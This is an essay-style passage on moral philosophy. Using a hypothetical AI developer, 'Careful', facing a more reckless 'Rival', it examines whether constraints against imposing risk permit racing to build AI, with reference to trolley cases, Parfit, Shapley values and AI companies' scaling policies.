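A developer in Careful's position would probably like to compare itself to the bystander at the switch. The comparison holds only if a threat is already under way and Careful redirects it without adding another. This would be true if Careful bought Rival, took over its half-finished AI and made it safer. Rival would have created the danger, and the total risk would fall from 10% to 4%. The comparison is also better if Rival has finished its AI and set a launch date than if it merely has plans, because plans, like a trolley in a depot, do not yet threaten anyone.

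In the example as described, Careful builds an AI that would not otherwise exist. If this makes Rival stop altogether, perhaps because there are no customers left, Careful creates a smaller threat that blocks a larger one, as with Kamm's bomb or the machine that holds up the ceiling. If Rival carries on but becomes safer, Careful's AI is like a bomb that only damages the trolley. If Rival carries on exactly as before, Careful has added a second threat to the first, like a second trolley sent down the same track.

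The table gives the total risk in each case, assuming as before that the two AIs fail independently. The 15% figure for a hurried Rival is invented.

| What happens | Risk from Rival's AI | Total risk | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful stays out | 10% | 10% | Letting the trolley run |
| Careful takes over Rival's AI and makes it safer | None separately | 4% | Turning the trolley |
| Careful builds and Rival stops | 0% | 4% | A bomb that stops the trolley |
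| Careful builds and Rival copies its precautions | 3% | 6.9% | A bomb that damages the trolley |
| Careful builds and Rival changes nothing | 10% | 13.6% | A second trolley |
| Careful builds and Rival hurries to catch up | 15% | 18.4% | A second trolley that speeds up the first |

The trolley cases seem to count against Careful in every row where it builds a new AI, even if Rival stops, but in those cases the new threat falls on someone who was safe. Suppose instead that a trolley has a 10% chance of hitting five people, and that a bomb would stop it but has a 4% chance of killing the same five. If there is no time to ask them, it seems clear that a bystander may set off the bomb. It also seems not to matter that the bomb is a new threat, while turning the trolley would not create one. Thomson's exemption is about how to distribute harm between people, and here the same five people are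 at risk either way.

So when the same people bear both risks, it matters much less whether Careful redirects a threat or creates one. It matters far more whether Careful blocks Rival's threat, because if it only adds its own, people are in more danger than before and the comparison with the bomb fails.

Careful also needs a reason to think that building the new AI is necessary. If Rival would become safer by copying Careful's precautions, Careful could publish them and build nothing. Only Rival's 3% risk would then remain, and Careful would not have imposed any. Building can be justified as a way of blocking Rival only if Rival would not adopt the precautions without a competitor that used them.

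Even then, the total risk is lower than 10% only if Rival's own risk falls below 6.25%, because 0.96 × (1 − 0.0625) = 0.9. If Rival's risk falls only from 10% to 7%, for example, the total risk rises slightly, to about 10.7%.

Careful must also decide before it knows how Rival will respond. Suppose Rival will either copy the precautions, which makes the total risk 6.9%, or change nothing, which makes it 13.6%. Building then lowers the expected total only if Rival is more than about 54% likely to copy the precautions. If Rival might also hurry, the required probability is higher.

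## Measuring one developer's risk: difference made or causal share

The risk Careful imposes by building can be measured in two ways. Its own AI has a 4% chance of killing everyone, but its entry also makes Rival safer, so the total risk is 3.1 percentage points lower than if Careful had stayed out. Careful seriously endangers everyone alive by the first measure but benefits them by the second. Anyone who sets a limit on the risk an agent may impose has to say which measure the limit applies to.

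### Three ways to do the sum

The counterfactual difference is the total risk if the agent acts, minus the total risk if it does not. For Careful this is

6.88% − 10% = −3.12 points.

The causal share is the part of the total risk that comes from the agent's own act or product. For Careful, this is 4 points no matter how Rival responds.

The mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a third measure in 1953 as a way to divide what a group produces among its members. To calculate each agent's share, we suppose that the agents enter one at a time, and we average how much that agent adds on entering over every possible order. The orders are only used for the calculation and have nothing to do with who really launches first. For two developers there are two orders, and we also need to know what risk Careful would impose if it were the only developer, which we'll assume is also 4%.

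- If Careful enters first, it adds 4 points. Rival then raises the total from 4% to 6.88%, which adds 2.88.
- If Rival enters first, it adds 10 points. Careful then lowers the total from 10% to 6.88%, which adds −3.12.

Careful's Shapley value is therefore (4 − 3.12) ÷ 2, or 0.44 points, and Rival's is (2.88 + 10) ÷ 2, or 6.44 points.

| Measure | Careful | Rival | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual difference | −3.12 | +2.88 | −0.24 |
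| Causal share | +4 | +3 | 7 |
| Shapley value | +0.44 | +6.44 | 6.88 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the actual total of 6.88%. The causal shares add up to slightly more because they double-count the small chance that both AIs fail. The counterfactual differences add up to less than zero because each developer's difference is measured with the other developer already present. It is as if two dangerous AIs had together made the world safer than it would be with neither.

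The Shapley value also has a weakness, because it depends on a situation that will never arise. If Careful had no competitor, it could perhaps take its time and impose a risk of only 1%. Its Shapley value would then be (1 − 3.12) ÷ 2, or about −1.1 points, even though its actual launch would be the same.

Whether Careful stays within ordinary limits on risk depends on the measure. Its causal share is far above them, and even its Shapley value of 0.44 points is 44 times a limit of one in 10,000. Careful falls below that limit only if we measure its risk by the counterfactual difference.

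### Parfit's miners

Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for looking at the difference an agent makes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A hundred miners are trapped underground, and the lift that will save them needs the weight of four people on a platform to raise it. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you go elsewhere, a fifth person standing by will take your place.

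On what Parfit calls the share-of-the-total view, each of the four rescuers saves a quarter of the miners. Your share would be 25 lives, which is more than the ten you could save elsewhere, so the view implies that you should join the others. But if you do, the ten people die and nobody gains, because the miners would have got out without you. Parfit concludes that you should ask what difference your act makes, which in this case means you should go and save the ten.

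The Shapley value leads to the same mistake here. Five people are willing to help and any four are enough, so by symmetry it credits each person with 20 lives, which is still more than ten.

Parfit's argument seems to apply directly to Careful. If Careful stays out because its own share of the risk would be 4 percentage points, everyone faces a 10% risk instead of 6.9%, much as the rescuer who counts his share of the miners saved leaves ten other people to die.

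However, a believer in constraints can accept everything Parfit says about the miners. Nobody in that case is forbidden to do anything. The rescuers all aim to get as many people out as possible, and none of them cares whose weight is on the platform. But if there is an agent-relative constraint against killing, it matters who kills. So the case shows how to measure the good an act does, but not how to measure an agent's compliance with a constraint.

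### Two shooters

Suppose X and Y shoot the same man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. The man would have died even if X had held his fire, so X made no difference, and the same is true of Y. If a killing counts against you only when it makes a difference, then neither shooter did anything wrong, even though the man was murdered.

The Shapley value does a little better, since it assigns each man half a killing. But it would assign each member of a firing squad of ten only a tenth of a killing, and it is hard to believe that a murderer can make his act less serious by recruiting more people. Causal share implies that both men killed him, as most people would say.

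Lawyers have dealt with similar cases, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house when either would have been enough. Under the ordinary legal test of causation, a defendant's act caused the damage only if the damage would not have happened without it, so neither defendant would be liable here. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré suggested a different test, which Richard Wright developed in the 1980s. Under their test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result.

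When X fired, his gun was loaded, his aim was good, the man was standing in front of him, and he pulled the trigger. Those conditions, none of which involves Y, were enough for the man to die, and the others would not have been enough if X hadn't pulled the trigger. So by this test X's shot was a cause of the death, and the same reasoning applies to Y's.

The test also works when no single contribution is enough. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. But any two mines form a sufficient set, and each is necessary to that set. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five owners liable.

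AI developers could be in the same position as the mine owners. Suppose ten companies each launch an AI with an independent 10% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If one company withdrew, the risk would fall by only 3.9 points, because there is a good chance that one of the other nine AIs would kill everyone anyway. The ten differences add up to about 39 points, which leaves about 26 points of risk that are not attributed to any company. The more reckless a company's competitors are, the smaller the difference it makes, and if their AIs were certain to kill everyone, it would make none.

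Parfit knew about this problem and discusses the case of the two shooters himself. He keeps the counterfactual measure but adds that an act which harms nobody can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. The relevant acts are those of the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, nobody would have been harmed. In the shooting case, that group is X and Y.

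To show why the group must be the smallest, Parfit imagines that X tricks someone into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save another person's life, but only by an act that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Y does this because the man is about to die anyway, and Parfit thinks Y acts rightly. If X had not used the poison, Y would have left the man alone, so the group that harms him consists of X alone.

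This reasoning has the surprising result that Careful's responsibility would depend on what it would have done in a world without Rival, which outsiders have almost no way to check. If Careful is building its AI only because Rival is, then everyone would be safe if Rival alone had acted differently, so Rival is the only member of the group that endangers people. But if Careful would have built its AI in any case, because there is money in it, then the risk would disappear only if both had acted differently, so both belong to the group.

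Parfit's account has another limitation for anyone who believes in constraints. He grants that Y *kills* the poisoned man and denies only that Y harms him. A constraint against killing applies to Y's act, even if it turns out to permit that act in these circumstances. A passer-by who shot the poisoned man for fun a minute before the poison worked would have made very little difference, but would clearly have violated the constraint.

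### Which things count as the agent's own

The legal test can't define causal share by itself, because it counts far too many things as causes. If Rival's AI kills everyone because nobody was there to make it safer, then Careful's staying out was also a necessary element of a sufficient set, and so was the work of the company that sold Rival its electricity. An electricity company that supplied both developers would have a causal share of 6.9%, more than either developer's.

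To get the 4% figure, then, a defender must combine the legal test with the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and with some rule about where one agent's act ends and another's begins. That may not be a serious problem, since anyone who believes in a constraint against killing already needs both the distinction and the rule. But it means that working out causal share requires moral views as well as physical facts.

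### Whether counting differences abandons the constraint

Suppose Careful adopts the rule "keep the difference I make to the risk as low as possible". It can stay out, build with great care or build in a hurry. The difference it makes is the total risk under the option it chooses minus 10%, the total risk if it stays out. Since that 10% is the same for every option, the option with the lowest difference is also the one with the lowest total. The rule contains the word "I", but it gives Careful the same aim as the agent-neutral rule, "that there be less risk".

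A more modest rule would only forbid Careful from *raising* the total risk by more than some limit. This is not quite the shared aim, because it doesn't require Careful to reduce risk, so Careful could stay out and make toys instead. But the rule could never forbid an act that lowers the total, so it is not a constraint in Scheffler's sense. Applied to the original case, it would imply that when A kills one stranger to prevent two killings, A has killed minus one person.

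The same point follows from the multiplying rule, which forbids Careful from building when 4*w* is greater than 7, where *w* is the weight given to an agent's own killings. The 4 is Careful's causal share, and the 7 is the amount by which it reduces Rival's risk. If *w* is 1, Careful can subtract 7 from 4 to get −3, which is its counterfactual difference apart from the small chance that both AIs fail. So a company that reports only the difference it makes has set *w* at 1, and its choice of measure assumes that there is no agent-relative constraint.

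Measuring differences person by person avoids this result. The rule would then be that you may not raise anybody's risk of death above what it would have been if you had done nothing. A breaks this rule, because the stranger would otherwise have lived. The rule forbids the killing even though the killing would save two people, so it is a real constraint. But it permits Careful to build, because each person's risk falls from 10% to 6.9%. This is probably the best measure available for someone who wants to keep the constraint against killing and also defend Careful.

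The rule again has trouble with the two shooters, because neither raised the man's risk of death. It would also allow an assassin to accept a contract whenever another equally good assassin was ready to take it. A defender could add that the exemption applies only if the act makes the victim safer, which would rule out the assassin and still permit Careful to build. But this assumes that the assassin's act is a killing that needs an exemption, and only the causal-share measure gives that result.

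Assessing Careful under a constraint therefore requires both figures. Causal share determines whether the constraint applies to what Careful does, and at 4% it does. Careful can cite the difference it makes, in total and for each person, as part of its defence. Whether the defence succeeds depends on how strong the constraint is, so it is a mistake to treat subtracting the risk that would exist without Careful as enough to settle the matter.

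### How Anthropic changed its measure

AI companies now draw a similar distinction in their safety frameworks, between the marginal risk discussed earlier and *absolute* risk, which is the total risk. The absolute risk from a company's own models is close to its causal share, while its marginal risk, measured against competitors' models, is close to the counterfactual difference it makes.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that will "keep risks below acceptable levels". Like an agent-relative constraint, this limits the risk the company itself imposes. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped that limit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, explains why. The earlier policy aimed to keep the risk from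 Anthropic's models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same, but from society's point of view "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

That is Careful's argument, and it is agent-neutral in form. Anthropic says the situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

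The older commitment always had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace it back to the first version of 2023, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. That resembles a constraint that gives way when enough is at stake. The second version, of 2024, widened the exception into the clause described earlier, which tests the difference made because it depends on how little risk Anthropic would add. Under version 3.0, Anthropic begins with weaker commitments that it will strengthen if competitors do or if it has a clear lead, whereas it used to begin with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors had weaker ones.

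Williams and Freund at first disliked the change because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably, mainly because the new version requires Anthropic to publish more about its safety goals and the risks of its models. Keeping the commitment and its escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

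Anthropic (2026) also attributed the change to the difficulty of meeting the old standards on its own. It cites the research organisation RAND, which reported that security against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". This would be a weak objection to a constraint against imposing risk, because a company that can't build safely can always comply by not building. The difficulty matters only if staying out would be worse, so the objection depends on the argument about the ecosystem.

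Version 3.4 defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower in light of the risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. The analysis depends largely on which risks count as unavoidable. Careful treats Rival's risk as unavoidable, but once Careful has launched, Rival can treat Careful's 4% the same way and say that Rival adds only 2.88 percentage points.

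Under the policy, Anthropic commits to acknowledging when it regards its models as posing significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk, meaning what they add to the risk from everyone's models, is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what part the comparison played in its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The chief executive and one other officer normally approve such an assessment. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must approve it too.

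Under rules like these, Careful could launch once it had published its belief that its AI had a 4% chance of killing everyone, explained why it was launching anyway, and persuaded its board and trustees. This requires much more than citing the difference Careful makes, and the public would learn of the 4% risk, which the figure of −3.1 points doesn't show. But it turns the constraint into a duty to disclose a risk and get approval for it inside the company, not from the people at risk.

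### Other companies' clauses

OpenAI's rules, in the version of April 2025 that Williams and colleagues reproduce, keep somewhat more of the constraint. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if it

- has rigorously confirmed that this has happened,
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
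- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

The second condition limits the counterfactual difference, while the last compares two companies. Careful's 4% risk is lower than Rival's 10% whatever Rival does next. But if Rival changes nothing, Careful's launch raises the total risk from 10% to 13.6%. OpenAI is sensible to require both conditions, because a company can be safer than its competitor and still put everyone in more danger.

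Meta's 2025 framework comes closest to the test that fails for the two shooters. A model reaches the framework's "critical" threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that model. Suppose two companies release models that could each help a terrorist build the same weapon. The terrorist needs only one, so neither model is uniquely enabling, and neither would count as critical under Meta's definition. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

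The other companies among the six surveyed are vaguer. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but still allows weaker security for a model with the same capabilities as publicly available models that have weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon measure how much more a model helps a user than existing tools do, and those tools may include other companies' models.

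Much of the GovAI brief is about whether companies can know how much difference they make. To lower its safeguards on this ground, a company has to establish that a competitor's model is dangerous enough, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not add much to the total risk. Companies find it hard to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Competitors' models are harder to assess because their makers keep some of the safeguards secret.

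Even with perfect information, the total risk might rise. In the terrorist example, it would stay the same only if terrorists knew which model had the weakest safeguards, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing by using two models together. Other dangers grow with the number of users. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second company that drops its precautions exposes its own customers to that harm, even though the first company had already dropped its own.

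Williams and colleagues also worry that the least responsible company would set the standard for all the others. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has had more fatal accidents. The comparison is fair, but Careful claims that its launch protects the people it endangers, whereas relaxing safety measures does not make the airline's passengers any safer. A company that lowers its safeguards merely because the harm will happen anyway is more like the second shooter than like Careful.

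### The August 2026 Risk Report

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers both the absolute risk from each danger and the marginal risk given that everyone else's models exist, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic gives its absolute risk ratings in words. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also rated the risk from AI that automates AI research as low, though with less confidence than before, and the risk from biological weapons as low but not negligible. As thezvi notes, these terms seem to have no strict definition. Readers can't tell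 whether a "low" risk is nearer to 4% or to one in a million, and a limit on causal share is of little use without that information.

A company whose absolute risk is low doesn't need Careful's defence. In an outside assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it had met this threshold, judging by what it expected of future models. At that threshold, Anthropic's policy recommends that every developer make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, but Anthropic does not commit itself to doing so alone unless it is clearly in the lead. Eadicicco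 (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that at the end of November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up. So a company that has given up a binding limit on its own risk may still choose to hold back.

The August report also argues that Anthropic does good by being at the frontier, through its safeguards, its openness about risks and its support for some safety laws, and concludes that the company's continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test. A marginal calculation weighs these benefits against the risk the company adds, and thezvi observes that the company can hardly be objective about them.

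The report lists ways in which Anthropic speeds up other developers. These developers train their own models on the outputs of Claude, Anthropic's AI, use Claude in their research, pick up Anthropic's ideas, and attract investment because Anthropic has shown what is possible. A measure confined to a company's own product leaves out these effects. A counterfactual measure should include them, which can change the result. Suppose Careful's launch brings Rival's risk down to 3% as before, but a third company copies Careful's AI without the safeguards and releases a version with a 5% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is then 1 − (0.96 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 11.5%. Careful's own AI still carries a risk of 4%, but the difference it makes has changed from −3.1 percentage points to +1.5.

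## Violating a constraint now to avoid violating it more later

In the cases so far, someone else would impose the larger risk. But a developer might impose a risk now to avoid imposing a larger one itself later. An agent-relative constraint limits what the agent itself does, so it might seem to imply that the developer should impose the smaller risk.

### Killing one to avoid killing five

Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, discusses Kamm's Guilty Agent case. You have set a bomb that will kill five people, and you now realise how wrong this was. The only way to save them is to shoot a sixth person and lay the body over the bomb. If you shoot, you will have killed one person rather than five.

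A constraint that required you to kill as few people as possible yourself would require you to kill someone now if that kept you from killing more people later. Steuwer reports that the great majority of writers on the subject think constraints should still apply in such cases, though Ulrike Heuer accepts that they don't. But Côté (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One’s Own Rights Violations*, describes deontologists as divided.

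Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, points out that the usual answer to Scheffler's puzzle, that your aim is "that I do not kill", doesn't settle what you should do when all the killings would be your own. Johnson rejects what she calls "mere agent-relativity", the view that you may violate a constraint to minimise your own violations. She defends a constraint that is relative to time as well as to the agent, so that your aim is roughly "that I do not kill now".

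It is easy to overlook that there is a choice to make. Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, lists four rules that would all forbid you to break a promise merely to stop two other people from breaking theirs:

1. Do not break promises.
2. Do not break promises when you are able to keep them.
3. Minimise your own promise-breaking.
4. At each moment, minimise your promise-breaking at that moment.

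The rules give different results when Sylvia has promised to do something for César today and other things for Asha and Beth next week, and through no fault of hers can keep either her promise to César or the other two. The third rule requires her to break her promise to César, and the fourth requires her to keep it. Under the first, she acts wrongly whatever she does. The second doesn't apply, at least if it concerns her ability to keep all three promises together.

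Johnson's view resembles the fourth rule, but she needs to explain why the time of an act should matter so much. According to Steuwer, she relies on the idea that any reason to give special importance to who acts is also a reason to give special importance to when they act. Steuwer doubts this, because you are equally responsible for every part of your life, and two moments of one life are not separate in the way two people are.

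He thinks the difference between one act and another is what matters. When you regret setting the bomb, that act is over, and your choice now is between killing the sixth person and letting the five die. Like Unruh, he thinks you owe the five special help but may not kill anyone to give it. Having already shot some people would be an odd reason to shoot another. Because the constraint protects people and not things, he thinks you could use a Monet to shield five equally great Magrittes from your bomb.

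This is a good answer when the earlier act is in the past, but it is less helpful to a developer worried about what it will do next year.

### Consistency over time

Côté argues that you have a duty to violate some rights now when this is necessary to keep yourself from violating more rights later, provided those rights are at least as stringent. He derives this duty from widely accepted requirements that choices be consistent.

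Consistency is a problem for a time-relative constraint. Suppose you learn on Monday that unless you kill one person on Tuesday, you will kill five on Wednesday. On Monday both killings are in the future, so the constraint gives you no reason to distinguish them, and killing one seems clearly less bad. On Tuesday the constraint forbids you to kill the one, although you have learned nothing new. If you obeyed it, you would abandon the plan you rightly preferred the day before, and four more people would die.

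A defender could reply that the constraint never required you to plan a killing, since it forbids both Tuesday's and Wednesday's. Hammerton objects that rules of this kind give no guidance in cases where morality surely does. He imagines Carlo, an anarchist who has a change of heart while throwing a grenade. It is too late to stop, but flicking his wrist to the left will kill one person, and flicking it to the right will kill two. A rule that simply forbids killing rules out both, yet Carlo should obviously flick left.

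Hammerton also considers a version in which the one would die instantly and the two only after a few minutes. If the constraint depended on when people die, it might require Carlo to kill the two, which is absurd. A constraint that depends on when he *acts* avoids this, because he would kill them all with the same throw. But it doesn't solve the problem of Monday and Tuesday, which involves two separate acts.

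You should spare both the one person on Tuesday and the five on Wednesday. Not trusting yourself to hold back on Wednesday does not justify killing the one on Tuesday. The problem of consistency arises only if something really prevents you from sparing all six.

### Whether you may treat your own wrongdoing as a fact

A driver might speed through a village because he predicts that, if he falls behind schedule, he will drive even faster past a school. His prediction may be accurate, but it is a poor excuse, since he himself will decide how fast to drive past the school.

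Schuessler (2020) answers the paradox by considering someone who claims that she must torture one person now to keep herself from torturing several people later. If she is free, she can refrain both times, and her own record is best if she does. Anyone who says she has to choose must explain why, perhaps because she is about to go mad or fall under the control of a mad scientist. But then, Schuessler argues, she would not be accountable for the later torture, so there would be no future violations of her own to set against the present one. Steuwer similarly argues in a footnote that you can't claim that harm now is necessary to prevent your own later harm if you could choose not to do the later harm.

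This leaves out people who are sane and free but know that they are weak. Katz (1999), in *Preempting Oneself*, uses an example from the life of Arthur MacArthur, father of Douglas MacArthur. When MacArthur was an army captain in New Orleans, a cotton broker who wanted to use army transport illegally offered him a large sum of cash and a night with a beautiful woman. MacArthur reported the bribe to Washington and asked for a transfer, explaining, "They are getting close to my price." Katz imagines that MacArthur's superiors refuse, and that he deliberately commits a minor offence so that they will punish him by sending him elsewhere. Is it wrong for him to commit the offence?

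Philosophers disagree about a milder case, which Katz takes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book and has time to do it, but if he accepts, he will never get around to writing the review. Possibilists say he should accept, because he can accept and then write it. Actualists say he should decline, because he wouldn't actually write it. But declining a review wrongs nobody, whereas MacArthur would have to commit an offence.

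Katz thinks each side is partly right. He imagines a man who can save ten lives, heroically and at great risk to himself, but only if he first tortures a child. A deontologist must say he may not torture the child. Yet if he does and then saves the ten, his life as a whole may deserve more credit than that of someone who did neither. Katz's explanation is that deontologists often refuse to add up good and bad when deciding what to do, but can't avoid adding them up when judging a whole life. So MacArthur probably should not commit the offence, although his moral record will be better if he does.

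Weakness does give people a reason to take precautions that wrong nobody. Hammerton notes that a rule concerned only with the present moment would not even require you to do an easy task today so that you can keep a promise next week. He suggests adding a second rule, that you minimise your violations over time, which applies only when it doesn't conflict with the first. The real MacArthur did what these rules would recommend when he deposited the money with the Treasury and asked his superiors to remove him from temptation.

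### Racing now and slowing down later

Now suppose an AI lab can race to launch a model today, with a 4% chance of killing everyone. The lead over its competitors would let it take its time over a more powerful model later and impose a risk of only 5%. If it holds back today, it will fall behind and rush the later model, imposing a risk of 12%.

The table adds the assumptions that the lab could take the same care later even without a lead and that the two launches fail independently.

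| What the lab does | Risk now | Risk later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races now, takes care later | 4% | 5% | 8.8% |
| Holds back now, rushes later | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| Holds back now, takes care later | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Races now, rushes later anyway | 4% | 12% | 15.5% |
| Launches neither model | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The lab would like to compare only the first two rows, because on that comparison racing lowers the total by 3.2 percentage points. Agent-relativity is no objection to this, since the lab itself would impose every risk in the table. The multiplying rule gives extra weight to an agent's own violations, but that weight applies equally to both rows, so it doesn't change which row has the lower total.

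A time-relative constraint can still forbid the lab to race. Suppose a violation now counts *v* times as much as an equal violation of one's own later. Racing imposes 4% now and, if everyone survives, 5% later, which adds 0.96 × 5%, or 4.8%. The rule forbids racing when

4*v* + 4.8 > 12, or *v* > 1.8.

Anyone who thinks you may not kill one person now to keep yourself from killing five later must set *v* above 5, so under the multiplying rule they must also forbid the lab from racing. Replacing certain killings with risks doesn't by itself weaken the constraint, just as it doesn't when the violations to be prevented are other people's.

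But this result depends on giving the present a special importance that is hard to justify. The lab can also point out that everyone is safer if it races now than if it holds back now and rushes later. Steuwer's defence of constraints is less useful here than in the Guilty Agent case, because the same people bear the risk now and later, and the lab sacrifices no sixth person for others.

The better objection is that the lab has left out the third and fifth rows. If it can hold back now and take care later, then even a rule that only requires the lab to minimise its own violations forbids it to race. The lab can't defend imposing a 4% risk as necessary to avoid imposing a 12% risk, because it is free not to impose the 12% risk anyway.

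The lab might reply that a company isn't a single person, and that its present managers may expect investors to replace them with more reckless people if it falls behind. That could well be true, but then the managers are imposing a risk to prevent *other people* from imposing a larger one, and an agent-relative constraint applies to them as it did to A. If the present managers would stay in charge, they have to explain why they could not delay the later model or, if necessary, close the company. Schuessler suggests that someone about to become a mad torturer might have to kill herself first, and closing a company is a much smaller sacrifice than that.

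Unlike the lab, a regulator that can't control what the lab does may reasonably treat its future recklessness as a fact, just as a parent may hide the car keys from a teenager who has promised not to drink. If the regulator could do nothing about the later launch, it might even prefer that the lab race now, but it doesn't follow that the lab is entitled to race.

The lab also predicts that it would not be careful after holding back, yet it asks others to trust that it would be careful after racing. These predictions are consistent, since a lead would reduce the pressure to rush, but the first gives others some reason to doubt the second. If the lab races and then rushes anyway, the total risk is 15.5%, the worst result in the table. Even if holding back would certainly lead to the 12% risk, racing lowers the expected total only if the lab is more than about 52% likely to slow down afterwards.

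### Anthropic's promise to slow down if it leads

A promise to use a lead for safety could make such a plan more believable. Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one. It applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic promises that it will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

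A model counts as highly capable if it passes Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One way to pass is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for AI progress to become about twice as fast as otherwise expected, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the speedup, and likely that progress will speed up further.

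By November 2026, as we saw, Anthropic had told investors that it had met this threshold. The promise would then depend mainly on whether the company was clearly ahead. If the evidence about its competitors is unclear, the promise doesn't apply. If the company is ahead and delays, the promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A long delay could end the promise by letting a competitor catch up, even if Anthropic still had no strong argument that its model was safe.

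This makes the promise a weak basis for racing. A lab that imposes 4% today in the hope of a lead may never get one, and the promise would then not require it to slow down. If several labs follow the same plan, at most one of them can end up clearly ahead. (Anthropic makes a second promise for the case in which every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument for safety. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if it has to.)

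Anthropic itself also decides whether it leads and whether the argument for safety is strong enough, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promise applies. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose changes, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish any change by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't need consent from the trust or anyone outside the company.

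Version 3.0, introduced in February 2026, replaced a stricter commitment, and Anthropic has already revised the threshold twice since then. In April it made what it called mostly clarifying changes, some of them substantive. In July it added that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the test of faster progress, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, which steady progress gives less reason to expect. That is sensible, but the change also makes the promise harder to trigger through that test.

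Anthropic has given some grounds for trust. It publishes a record of its changes, and shows its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. It has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. If a report on a highly capable model leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must see the missing parts and publish an assessment. An outside party also checks about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures, though not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even where the appendix doesn't require it, and its pause in November suggests that it meant this.

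These measures make it harder to break the promise secretly, but they don't give anyone outside the company the power to enforce it. Anthropic says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. A lab that expects to be tempted later can help set up such an arrangement now, without imposing a 4% risk on anyone.

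## Exceptions when a catastrophe is at stake

Careful could accept a constraint against imposing a 4% risk on everyone and still claim an exception. It might say that nobody should keep a rule when keeping it endangers humanity's survival.

Many believers in constraints accept exceptions when a catastrophe is at stake. Threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology, is the view that a constraint holds unless breaking it would avert a large enough harm. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, criticises a version that the legal philosopher Michael Moore defends. According to Moore, you may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others from torture or death, but you may, and perhaps must, if enough people are in danger.

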